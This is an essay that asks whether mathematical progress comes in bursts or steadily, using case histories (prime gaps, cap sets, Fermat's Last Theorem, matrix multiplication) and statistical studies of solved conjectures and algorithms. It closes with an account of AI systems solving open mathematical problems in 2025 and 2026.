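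Charton and colleagues, at the company Axiom Math, soon reached 212 by sharpening Stadlmann's argument and running numerical searches on a computing cluster. OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* reached 186 with a proof by an AI model. The paper also notes that the second group project had proposed in 2014 to enlarge the range of the weights by using stronger results about divisors, but had not done so because the integrals were hard to evaluate for patterns of about 50 numbers. One promising direction had therefore been in print for twelve years, but it lacked a workable way to do the calculation and perhaps enough people looking for one.

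Related bounds also suggest that a record can stand for years even when known ideas could greatly improve it. For three primes close together instead of two, the group's bound was 398,130, which Stadlmann later lowered to 396,504. In October 2026, *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) lowered it to 31,140, nearly 13 times smaller. Lewulis adapted a type of weight that Maynard had already used for very large patterns, and calculated its effect directly instead of estimating it. Another preprint soon lowered the bound to 20,370.

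Progress within the new burst quickly became harder. Weijie Su, who led OpenAI's work, said in an interview by 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that getting to 188 went fairly smoothly, but the last step, from 188 to 186, took the most work. He did not consider 186 a major mathematical breakthrough and expected others to beat it soon. Sharifi (2026), in *Prime gaps at most 182*, lists a smaller bound dated 4 September.

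Mathematicians also know roughly where this line of work must end, and they know it from the theory of the method rather than from a curve fitted to past records. If a strong conjecture about remainders is true, existing methods give a bound of 6. They cannot reach 2, because they cannot reliably distinguish numbers with an even number of prime factors from those with an odd number.

The search for unusually long gaps between primes paused for even longer. *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve* (2026) lists the early records. Backlund showed in 1929 that some gaps are about twice the average, Brauer and Zeitz raised this to four times in 1930, and Westzynthius proved in 1931 that gaps can exceed any multiple of the average. Paul Erdős found a stronger bound in 1935. Robert Rankin improved it in 1938 by a factor that grows so slowly that it is still about 1 for numbers with a million digits.

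For the next 76 years, mathematicians improved only the constant in front of Rankin's formula, although Erdős offered $10,000 for a proof that it could be made arbitrarily large. In August 2014, Ford, Green, Konyagin and Tao proved this, and Maynard proved it separately by adapting the method developed for short gaps. This is evidence that bursts of progress are not independent, since an idea that leads to progress on one problem can soon help solve another.

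### Cap sets and Fermat's Last Theorem

The cap set problem is a clearer example of a single idea producing a burst of progress. It can be explained with the card game SET, in which each card has four features, such as colour and shape, with three possible values each. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection with no set in it has 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians want to know how this maximum grows with n when the cards have n features and the deck has 3^n cards.

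In 1995 Roy Meshulam proved that the largest share of the cards that contains no set shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of features on each card. Progress over the next two decades was slight. On 5 May 2016, Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach posted a short solution to a similar problem. Within about ten days, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had separately adapted it to cap sets, proving that the maximum number of cards without a set grows no faster than about 2.756^n. Going from 100 features to 101 lowers the old limit on the share by about 1% and the new one by about 8%.

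The argument takes only a few pages:

1. Write each card as a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and do all arithmetic with remainders on division by 3. Any two different cards x and y form a set with exactly one other card, −x − y.
2. Let A be a collection that contains no set. If A is large, there is a polynomial P of fairly low degree that is zero on every card outside A but not on many of the cards in A.
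3. Make a table with a row and a column for each card in A, and put P(−x − y) in row x and column y. If x and y differ, the third card is outside A and the entry is zero. If they are the same, −x − x = x and the entry is P(x). All the nonzero entries are therefore on the diagonal.
4. A table of this kind with many nonzero entries has a high rank, which means that it takes many simple tables to build it. But a polynomial of low degree always gives a table of low rank. So A cannot be large.

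Other mathematicians quickly applied the method to other problems. Tao recast it in a more general form the same month, and by the end of June Eric Naslund and Will Sawin had used it on a question of Erdős about families of sets. But progress on the main bound then stopped, and at the end of 2023 the best upper bound still grew like 2.756^n. The pace of progress was no guide to what came next, either in the slow years before 2016 or during the rapid advance that May.

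Fermat's Last Theorem had a much longer history of partial results. Pierre de Fermat wrote in about 1637 that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Leonhard Euler dealt with n = 3 in the eighteenth century, and others proved the cases n = 5 and n = 7 in 1825 and 1839. Around 1850 Ernst Kummer found a method that covered nearly all exponents below 100. By 1993 mathematicians had used computers to extend the check to every exponent up to four million. Measured by the range of exponents covered, progress was steady and even accelerating, but it did not help predict when somebody would prove the theorem for all exponents.

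The proof came from another part of mathematics. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that a solution with exponent p would produce a curve, y² = x(x − a^p)(x + b^p), that contradicted a conjecture about such curves. The conjecture grew out of work in the 1950s and had no connection with Fermat. Ken Ribet proved in 1986 that Frey was right, so proving the relevant part of the conjecture would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, found a gap in it, and repaired it with Richard Taylor in September 1994.

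After three and a half centuries, the final stage therefore took about ten years. Wiles worked on the proof for seven years, mostly in secret, so the work was much steadier than the apparent burst of progress in the published results.

### Results built over decades

The classification of finite simple groups does not fit the burst account well. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem shows that every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

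About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in hundreds of papers totalling more than 10,000 pages. The work built on a 255-page paper that Walter Feit and John Thompson published in 1963, and in 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme for the rest. Gorenstein declared the proof finished in the early 1980s, but one part was incomplete until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap with more than 1,000 further pages. Mathematicians found important new ideas along the way, but no single idea let them finish the rest quickly.

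The proof advanced gradually, but the sporadic groups were discovered in bursts, so the pattern of progress in this subject depends on which of the two is measured. Émile Mathieu found five of the groups between 1861 and 1873. Nobody found a sixth until Zvonimir Janko did in 1965, and mathematicians identified the remaining 20 in about ten years. The discoveries then stopped because there were no more groups to find.

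Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt much of algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, deliberately developed general theory until a problem became easy, rather than aiming for a sudden breakthrough. In *Récoltes et Semailles*, a memoir from the 1980s, he compares a problem to a nut, which one can attack with a hammer and chisel or soak until the shell opens under the pressure of a hand. He also compares it to a piece of hard ground that a rising sea slowly surrounds and dissolves.

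The main test was a group of conjectures that André Weil published in 1949. Grothendieck and many collaborators wrote thousands of pages of theory and had proved most of the conjectures by the mid-1960s. Pierre Deligne proved the last and hardest one in 1973. He could not have done it without the theory, but he also needed an ingenious argument that Grothendieck had not planned, so even in this case the theory was not enough by itself. Counting only solved problems would leave out most of the work that led to the proof.

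### Whether mathematics has revolutions

The best-known general account of uneven progress is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists normally solve puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm. Results that don't fit accumulate until they cause a crisis, and a new framework then replaces the old one.

The historian Michael Crowe denied in 1975 that revolutions happen in mathematics. He counted a change as a revolution only if it overthrew something and discarded it for good, and mathematicians rarely discard a proved theorem. Euclid's geometry, for example, survived the discovery of other geometries in the nineteenth century. Crowe did allow for revolutions in notation, methods and standards of proof. Joseph Dauben replied in 1984 that a change can be revolutionary without refuting anything, if it transforms the subject and older work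 loses its central place. His examples were the Greek discovery of lengths whose ratio cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers and Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets.

Most of this dispute is about what to call a revolution, and neither position implies a particular rate of progress. But if Crowe is right that mathematicians keep nearly everything they prove, the total of proven results rises in bursts, stays level in slow periods, and hardly ever falls.

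*Mathematics for and by human cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) comes closer to the claim about bursts. In Aenugu's account, mathematicians combine their existing tools until they reach an impasse, break it with a new formalism, and then explore what the new tools can do. John Napier, for example, invented logarithms after complaining about the tedium of long multiplications. Aenugu also proposes that it makes sense to look for a new concept when finding it and using it to solve the problem is expected to take less effort than continuing with the old tools.

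If people follow this rule even roughly, a slowdown makes a new idea more likely, because more of them start looking for one. The burst argument's assumption that the pace of results doesn't help predict when the next idea will come would then be too strong. But the effect may be small. Aenugu leaves open how people find new concepts, and the 76-year pause in the search for long prime gaps shows that an impasse and a cash prize don't always produce one quickly.

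### How a field can empty

A field can also stall because people leave it. *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), by William Thurston, describes one case. In the early 1970s Thurston proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some were advising students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out".

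Research on foliations declined even though, in Thurston's view, interesting and approachable questions remained. One cause was that the papers were written in a conventional style that was hard to follow for anyone without the same background. Another was that mathematicians wanted to understand the subject for themselves, and a stream of finished theorems left them with less to do. When Thurston later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining the ideas and building up shared background, and left more of the proofs to others. That field grew, and research on foliations eventually revived as well.

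Success itself causes this kind of plateau, which could easily be mistaken for a shortage of ideas. The difference matters to a forecaster because a field that slowed when researchers left can speed up again as soon as they return. Something similar may have happened with prime gaps in 2026, when several AI companies started working on the problem within a few weeks of one another.

Attention also helps to explain why some promising projects fail. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a retrospective by participants, reports that several other Polymath projects began with comparable energy but stalled after their first ideas met obstacles that seemed insurmountable and participation fell too low to sustain them. Because both happened together, it is hard to tell which stopped the work.

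### Theorems and understanding

Whether mathematics advances in bursts depends partly on what counts as progress. Thurston objected to starting with the question of how mathematicians prove theorems, because it assumes that progress consists of proving theorems. He preferred to ask, "How do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?" (quoted in *Rereading Thurston*, 2017).

A proof can settle a question without giving people much idea of why the answer is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to thousands of cases, which a computer checked. Williamson treats this as the standard example of such a proof, and adds a more extreme one from 2016, a computer proof about Pythagorean triples that takes up 200 terabytes. On a list of solved problems, each of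 these counts as much as a proof that transforms a subject.

Understanding can also come before proof. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes a theorem that was easy to prove once the right definitions were in place. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding the concepts to express it. Bessis never published the paper on this theorem in a journal, but used one of its definitions to solve a well-known conjecture, and that solution made Bessis's reputation. Bessis, who did both, calls the person who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the better mathematician who wrote the definitions.

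If this is common, some plateaus in the record of theorems are periods when understanding is growing. The years Grothendieck spent developing theory would be a large example, and the conjecture from the 1950s that made the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem possible would be another. Understanding might then grow more smoothly than the record of theorems. This is difficult to test because nobody has a good way to measure understanding.

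### The weakness of chosen cases

Case histories can show that bursts happen, but not how common they are. Breakthroughs are easier to remember and retell than the thousands of papers that each improve a result slightly, because a breakthrough has a date and usually a few names attached. The eight cases Aenugu uses to support the cycle of impasse and invention, including Fourier series and the number zero, are all celebrated successes. Prime gaps, cap sets and Fermat's Last Theorem are also famous because somebody made a breakthrough.

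Opinions from eminent mathematicians have a similar problem. *As Thurston Says* criticises writers on mathematical practice for drawing general conclusions from isolated quotations, and reviews evidence that mathematicians' views of their own work are diverse and unstable. Thurston's essay is one of its main examples. His account of foliations is good evidence about that field because he was at the centre of it, but it cannot show how often mathematicians leave a field in this way.

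Even within a single case, the answer can depend on what one tracks, as it does for the finite simple groups. A fairer test would start with a list of problems drawn up before anyone knew which would be solved, and record the date of each solution.

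## Counts of solved problems and improved bounds

Several researchers have collected dates for lists of mathematical problems and algorithms. In these records, many problems go decades without progress before one large improvement, while some fields improve by about the same amount every year. The difference comes partly from how researchers measure progress and partly from how many separate problems they add together.

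### How long conjectures stay open

In December 2010, New Scientist published an estimate that the P versus NP problem had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The estimate was based on how long 18 other problems had stayed open before mathematicians solved them. Readers objected that this sample leaves out the problems that have stayed open longest.

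In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) repeated the exercise with open problems included. They took about 160 conjectures from a Wikipedia list and found usable dates for 144, of which 60 were solved and 84 still open in January 2012. They then simulated mathematicians posing conjectures at a rate that grew 2% a year, gave each conjecture a random waiting time, and looked for the distribution of waiting times that best reproduced the real data.

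The simplest distribution that fitted has a constant 1% chance of a solution each year. This gives an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years, after which half of all conjectures are still open. It also makes a conjecture that has been open for two centuries as likely to be solved next year as one posed last month. That is consistent with the burst argument, in which past results don't help predict the next idea. But the sample was too small to show whether the chance is constant. Three other distributions, in which the chance changes with a conjecture's age, fitted about as well.

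Hisano and Sornette put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41%. This is the chance of a conjecture being solved within 53 years at 1% a year, counting from 1971, when the problem was posed. But the problem was still open in 2012, so at a constant 1% a year, its chance of being solved in the next 12 years was only about 11%. It was still unsolved at the end of 2024, as people should have expected from the model.

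The research group AI Impacts made a similar dataset in 2014 and updated it in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes the method, a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use for survival times. Suppose that 100 conjectures are still open at age 50 and mathematicians solve 10 of them before age 60. Then 90% stay open through that decade, and multiplying the shares for successive periods gives the fraction still open at any age. A conjecture posed 30 years ago and still open counts in the first three decades and then drops out, so nobody has to guess when it will be solved. The resulting curve closely fits a constant chance of being solved of about 0.6% a year, which is a half-life of 117 years.

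Both datasets depend on which conjectures people remember. Hisano and Sornette think theirs lacks many conjectures that mathematicians solved within a few years or decades, which would make the typical time to a solution look too long. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make that time look too short.

Neither study directly tests for bursts, because both measure time from the date each conjecture was posed. If one new method settled twenty conjectures in a single year, and mathematicians had posed them in twenty different decades, each would have been solved at a different age. The chance of a conjecture being solved could therefore be constant across ages even if solutions came in strong bursts by calendar year.

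### How algorithms improve

Algorithms give a better measure of the size of each advance, because researchers can often prove how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of operations grow more slowly with input size. They found 163 improvements after the first algorithm in each family, an average of 1.44 per family.

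One family of algorithms finds the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in a list. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ operations for a list of n numbers. Researchers reduced this to n² and then n log n within two years, and to n in 1982. For a list of a million numbers, that is roughly a trillionfold reduction in five years. Progress then ended because any method must read every number in the list.

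Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, and about 40% fell in between. The high averages reflect occasional large jumps rather than steady growth. In the family that builds optimal search trees, for example, two papers published in 1971 cut the work from exponential in n to about n log n, and nobody has lowered it since. Sherry and Thompson describe improvements as "large, but infrequent", in contrast to the smooth progress of computer hardware.

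Their measure partly guarantees this result. An algorithm's proven growth rate can change only in steps, and programming work that makes the algorithm run 5% faster doesn't count. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) mostly measured performance instead and found much smoother progress.

| Area | Typical gain per year |
|---|---|
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 5–15% better performance |
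| Chess programs | about 50 Elo points |
| Go programs | about one stone of handicap |
| Largest number factored | about 5.5 digits |
| Some solvers for planning problems (mixed integer programming) | roughly doubled speed |

Faster hardware accounted for about half of the progress in chess and Go, and also contributed to the gains in factoring. Gains varied from year to year but were rarely zero. Grace warns that looking at areas that are easy to measure, especially those chosen after they had improved, probably makes progress seem faster than it usually is.

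The larger study's method records only steps, so it cannot identify steady improvement in any of its 113 families. Grace's six areas show that steady improvement is common when researchers measure working programs, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to show how common it is.

Sherry and Thompson also found a slowdown. Researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. The easy improvements may have run out, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods. Another cause is that many problems have been successfully finished. According to *Algorithm Improvement* (2022), a keynote abstract on the same line of research, nearly two thirds of the algorithm problems already have a method whose growth rate cannot be beaten.

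### Discoveries up to August 2026

On 14 August 2026 METR published a note on whether AI had changed the overall rate of discovery. METR collected long time series from software security, mathematics and optimisation, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026.

| Series | Before 2026 | 2026, up to the note |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in cURL, a data-transfer program | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
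| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Ben Green's list of open problems | 13 of 101 entries resolved in 2019–2025 | 3, one of them only half resolved |
| The Open Problems Project, in computational geometry | 17 of 78 resolved, 13 of them by 2010 | none |
| Stockfish, a chess program | about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | no clear change |

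METR found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws, a likely one in mathematics and no clear one in optimisation. The rise in reported flaws was too large to be chance. cURL had 36 reports by 24 June, compared with about four expected at the 2025 rate. But serious flaws increased less than minor ones, and flaws that attackers were known to exploit increased much more slowly. The figures also depend on how hard people searched, and METR suggests that heavy spending on AI searches may explain much of the difference between security and other fields.

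The evidence from mathematics was weaker. Researchers submitted 743 combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv in July, up from 377 in January, but the number of papers doesn't measure the number of discoveries. Among problems on well-known lists, AI had helped to solve the Jacobian conjecture, one entry on Green's list and half of another that year. METR considered this weak evidence of acceleration.

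Green's list is close to a fair test because Green, a mathematician who works on prime numbers and related subjects, chose the problems in advance. But he has since revised it, and METR's count for 2026 includes solutions he had not yet marked. Solutions to the Open Problems Project's problems have slowed recently, with one each in 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2024, but that list has also changed, and METR lacked the dates on which problems were added. Solutions to any fixed list also tend to slow down because mathematicians solve the easier problems first.

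Stockfish is the clearest example of steady progress. A third party has each new version play 20,000 games against the same older version, on one machine with the same time limits, so faster hardware cannot affect the result. Stockfish gained about 675 points between 2013 and 2026. None of seven optimisation series, including this one and the nanoGPT speedrun, showed a change of slope comparable to the one in security. METR found this puzzling, since AI systems had set several individual optimisation records.

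METR used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and expected mistakes even after checking the agents' work. The note also covers only public discoveries. AI companies may be finding better algorithms and keeping them secret, which would hide an acceleration in the area that matters most for language models.

### Telling a burst from chance

Green's list averaged just under two solutions a year. With so few, some years will have several solutions and others few or none, even if nothing about the subject has changed.

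Suppose that solutions arrive independently at a constant average rate of two a year. The probability of exactly k solutions in a year is then given by the Poisson formula:

P(k) = e^(−2) × 2^k / k!

1. The chance of no solutions is e^(−2), or about 14%.
2. The chances of one, two and three solutions are about 27%, 27% and 18%.
3. These add up to about 86%, so the chance of four or more is also about 14%.

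Over ten years, there is a 77% chance of at least one year with none and a 79% chance of at least one year with four or more. A historian could easily describe such a decade as a breakthrough followed by stagnation.

A simple test compares the spread of the yearly counts with the spread that chance would produce. Take the difference between each year's count and the average, square it, add up the squares and divide by the average. If solutions arrive independently at a constant rate, the result should be near the number of years minus one. These two invented decades each have 20 solutions:

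| Decade | Solutions in each year | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1, 3, 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, 2, 2 | 6 |
| Second | 0, 0, 7, 5, 1, 0, 0, 6, 1, 0 | 36 |

By chance, the value would be about 9 and would exceed 17 only one time in 20. The first decade is no more uneven than chance would predict, even though one year had no solutions and another had four. A value as high as the second decade's would occur by chance less than one time in 10,000, so the bursts in that decade need an explanation other than chance.

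The same reasoning supports METR's caution about Green's list. At the 2019 to 2025 rate, one would expect about 1.2 solutions in the eight months after the last revision. The chance of three or more is about one in eight, even when the half-resolved problem counts as a full solution. The list is also too short to rule out bursts, because with only 13 solutions in seven years, the test could easily miss moderate ones.

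### The matrix-multiplication record

Counts treat every advance as equal. The record for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, also shows how large each advance was.

The usual method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on larger matrices if we divide each one into four blocks, divide those blocks the same way, and so on, with the same saving at every stage. Doubling n then multiplies the work by about seven, so the work grows like n^2.8074 (2^2.8074 ≈ 7). Mathematicians have since tried to find the lowest possible exponent, which they call ω. It cannot be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries.

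Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, lists the main records up to 6 October 2026. Adding the result that OpenAI released on the same day gives this history:

| Period | Lowest proven exponent | Fall | New records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 to 1990 | 2.8074 to 2.3755 | 0.4319 | 7 |
| 1990 to early October 2026 | 2.3755 to 2.3712 | 0.0043 | 10 |
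| OpenAI's result, 6 October 2026 | 2.3712 to 2.25 | 0.1212 | 1 |

The early progress came mostly from new techniques. The exponent did not improve for nine years after Strassen, and then five records in four years brought it below 2.5. *Partial and weighted matrix multiplication* (2024) attributes these improvements to using the same kind of recursion with increasingly general starting points. Victor Pan, for example, started from rectangular matrices, and Arnold Schönhage from products in which some entries are missing. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd then developed a method that reached 2.3755 in 1990.

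For the next 36 years mathematicians refined that method. No record appeared for two decades, and six improvements after 2010 lowered the exponent by only 0.0024 in total. The ten records set after 1990 together lowered the exponent by only 1% as much as the seven set in the two decades before, so someone who only counted records would have missed the slowdown.

*More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024), which set the 2.371339 record, explains that about ten years of papers had been slowly approaching the method's known limit of 2.3078. At first, AI only continued this refinement. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues used machine-learning techniques and AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's AI system for improving programs, to lower the exponent by another 0.00016 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*).

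METR's note, from the same month, reported no sign of acceleration in this series. That was a fair description of the record at the time, but less than two months later OpenAI's proof lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. This fall was 28 times as large as all the earlier progress since 1990, and would have taken about 700 years at the average pace of 2010 to 2024.

The proof got past the old limit by starting from polynomial multiplication, which can be done with unusually few multiplications of numbers. Multiplying two polynomials with ten coefficients each, term by term, takes 100 multiplications. But the product has only 19 coefficients, so its values at 19 points determine it, and each value can be found with one multiplication, of the two polynomials' values at that point. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) describes how the proof turns combinations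 of these polynomial products into matrix products.

Other results followed quickly, as the burst account predicts. Amanov and colleagues used the same ideas to improve the bounds for rectangular matrices, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) turned the proof into an explicit algorithm. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave another version that works in every number system where division is possible.

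Amanov and colleagues also showed that these ingredients could not produce an exponent below 9/4. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can produce one. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, calls the exponent a central mystery of algorithms since the late 1960s and recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the answer was 2. The series has therefore reached its final value, well above the 2 that many experts expected.

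The record does not measure practical speed. Constant factors aside, the fall from 2.3712 to 2.25 would make multiplying matrices with a million rows about five times as fast. In practice those factors determine which method is faster, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of OpenAI's October results, notes that the 9/4 proof gives no competitive method for any particular size of matrix.

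### How bursts in separate fields add up

A subject can grow smoothly even if every field within it advances in bursts, as long as the bursts come at different times. Suppose a field has a one-in-ten chance each year of a burst that produces 20 results, and produces none in other years. It averages two results a year, with a standard deviation of six.

For k independent fields, the average total is 2k, but the typical deviation is 6√k because the fields' deviations partly cancel.

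| Fields | Average results per year | Typical deviation | Deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 300% |
| 25 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 100 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 900 | 1,800 | 180 | 10% |

If the number of fields also grows by a fixed percentage each year, the yearly total grows roughly exponentially, although no single field does. Grace's data on SAT solvers show this kind of averaging. Over two years, some puzzles took almost as long to solve as before and others took a tiny fraction of the time, yet overall performance rose by 5–15% a year.

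The number of solved conjectures may be another example. Hisano and Sornette fitted exponential growth of 3.5% a year to the total solved between 1850 and 2000, so under their fit the total eventually doubles about every 20 years. The fit is rough, since their published formula gives a negative number of solved conjectures before 1955. A total can also grow smoothly without growing exponentially. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that knowledge as a whole grows by about the same amount each year.

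The cancelling also depends on the fields being independent. Ideas spread between fields, as when the method for short prime gaps helped with long ones, and a new tool can speed up many fields at once. In the example above, a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of fields would keep the typical deviation at about 95% of the average, however many fields there were. AI could be such a tool, and if it speeds up work on many problems in the same year, the total will jump too.

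The apparent lesson of history therefore depends largely on the choice of field. The matrix exponent depends on one problem and a handful of methods, so its record consists of leaps and long stalls. A forecaster who looked only at the exponent in August 2026 would have expected almost no progress and missed the largest fall in decades. Stockfish's rating combines the effects of many small changes to one program and has risen by about the same amount each year for 13 years, so extending its line from almost any point since 2013 would have given a roughly correct forecast.

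## Mathematics done by AI in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the best AI systems could solve most of the problems in a contest for school students. In November 2026 a mathematician working with one of them proved the Riemann hypothesis. The largest results came within a few months of one another, so they look like the bursts that the argument from mathematics describes, but a steady rise in ability could produce the same cluster.

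### From contest problems to open conjectures

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, each worth seven points, over two days. Each answer is a proof that can run to several pages, and AI systems had failed badly at such problems until 2025, according to Scientific American. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI's model had about as much time as the students and no access to the internet or to Lean, according to a post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025).

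For First Proof, a test held in February 2026, leading experts supplied ten research problems. They had solved the problems but not yet published the solutions, so a model could not look them up. At least a couple had been open for years before the experts solved them. Each attempt had to be a complete proof in a specialised field, which usually only another specialist could mark. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that an internal model tried all ten and that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. OpenAI had also believed a sixth was correct, until experts showed that it was wrong.

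At about the same time, models began to settle open questions, starting with minor ones. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems that vary widely in difficulty, and a public archive tracks them. In January 2026 Storyboard18 reported that several had moved from "open" to "solved" within weeks, with AI credited for many of them. The model sometimes worked alone and sometimes helped by finding earlier work that people had overlooked.

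AI first settled a famous conjecture in May. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. By mid-August, AI had also helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, which METR included in its survey of discoveries. The conjecture was that if polynomial formulas turn one list of complex numbers into another, and the change can be undone near every point, then polynomial formulas can undo it everywhere.

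On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the main result on each problem had not improved for at least a decade. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of tokens in total. Willison (2026) read this as up to $2,000 for each problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success.

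OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, using far more computing. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that it can blow up under a smooth outside force, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies this. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that a flow can blow up with no outside force.

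### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI published results on hundreds of open problems at once. It released 722 papers in 372 groups, one group per problem, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* explains. Reports give different totals because some count papers and others count problems. Quanta Magazine later put the number of results at 377.

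OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had given the model, which it had not done in August. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the shares used to calculate the table.

| | Problems | Share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Some result published | 372 | 9.3% |
| Fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |
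| Complete proof in Lean | about 156 | 3.9% |

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching through cases. Most of the others are general proofs.

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000 per result.

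That figure excludes failed attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. The true figures may be higher, because only runs that find a proof can stop early. Even so, $17,000 would pay a researcher for only a few months.

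Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the results important enough to have earned a person a Fields Medal. One of them concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, which determine how evenly the primes are spread. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that they all lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge that gets narrower higher up the strip. The model's 199-page proof rules them out within 1/8 of either edge, at every height.

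The new result limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^100, ignoring smaller factors, this guarantees about the first 10 digits of the count. The full hypothesis would reduce the error to roughly x^(1/2), which would guarantee about 47 digits.

### From 3-SAT to the Riemann hypothesis

Three weeks later OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which n switches must be set on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be met by setting any one of three switches correctly. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis said that for any method that solves every case, the number of steps must grow exponentially with n. The number of steps in OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than that. Anthropic posted its own refutation, built on an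 algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on 16 October. Researchers published simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

In early November an AI proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The result rules out very large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that open problems were by then being solved too quickly for him to cover each one.

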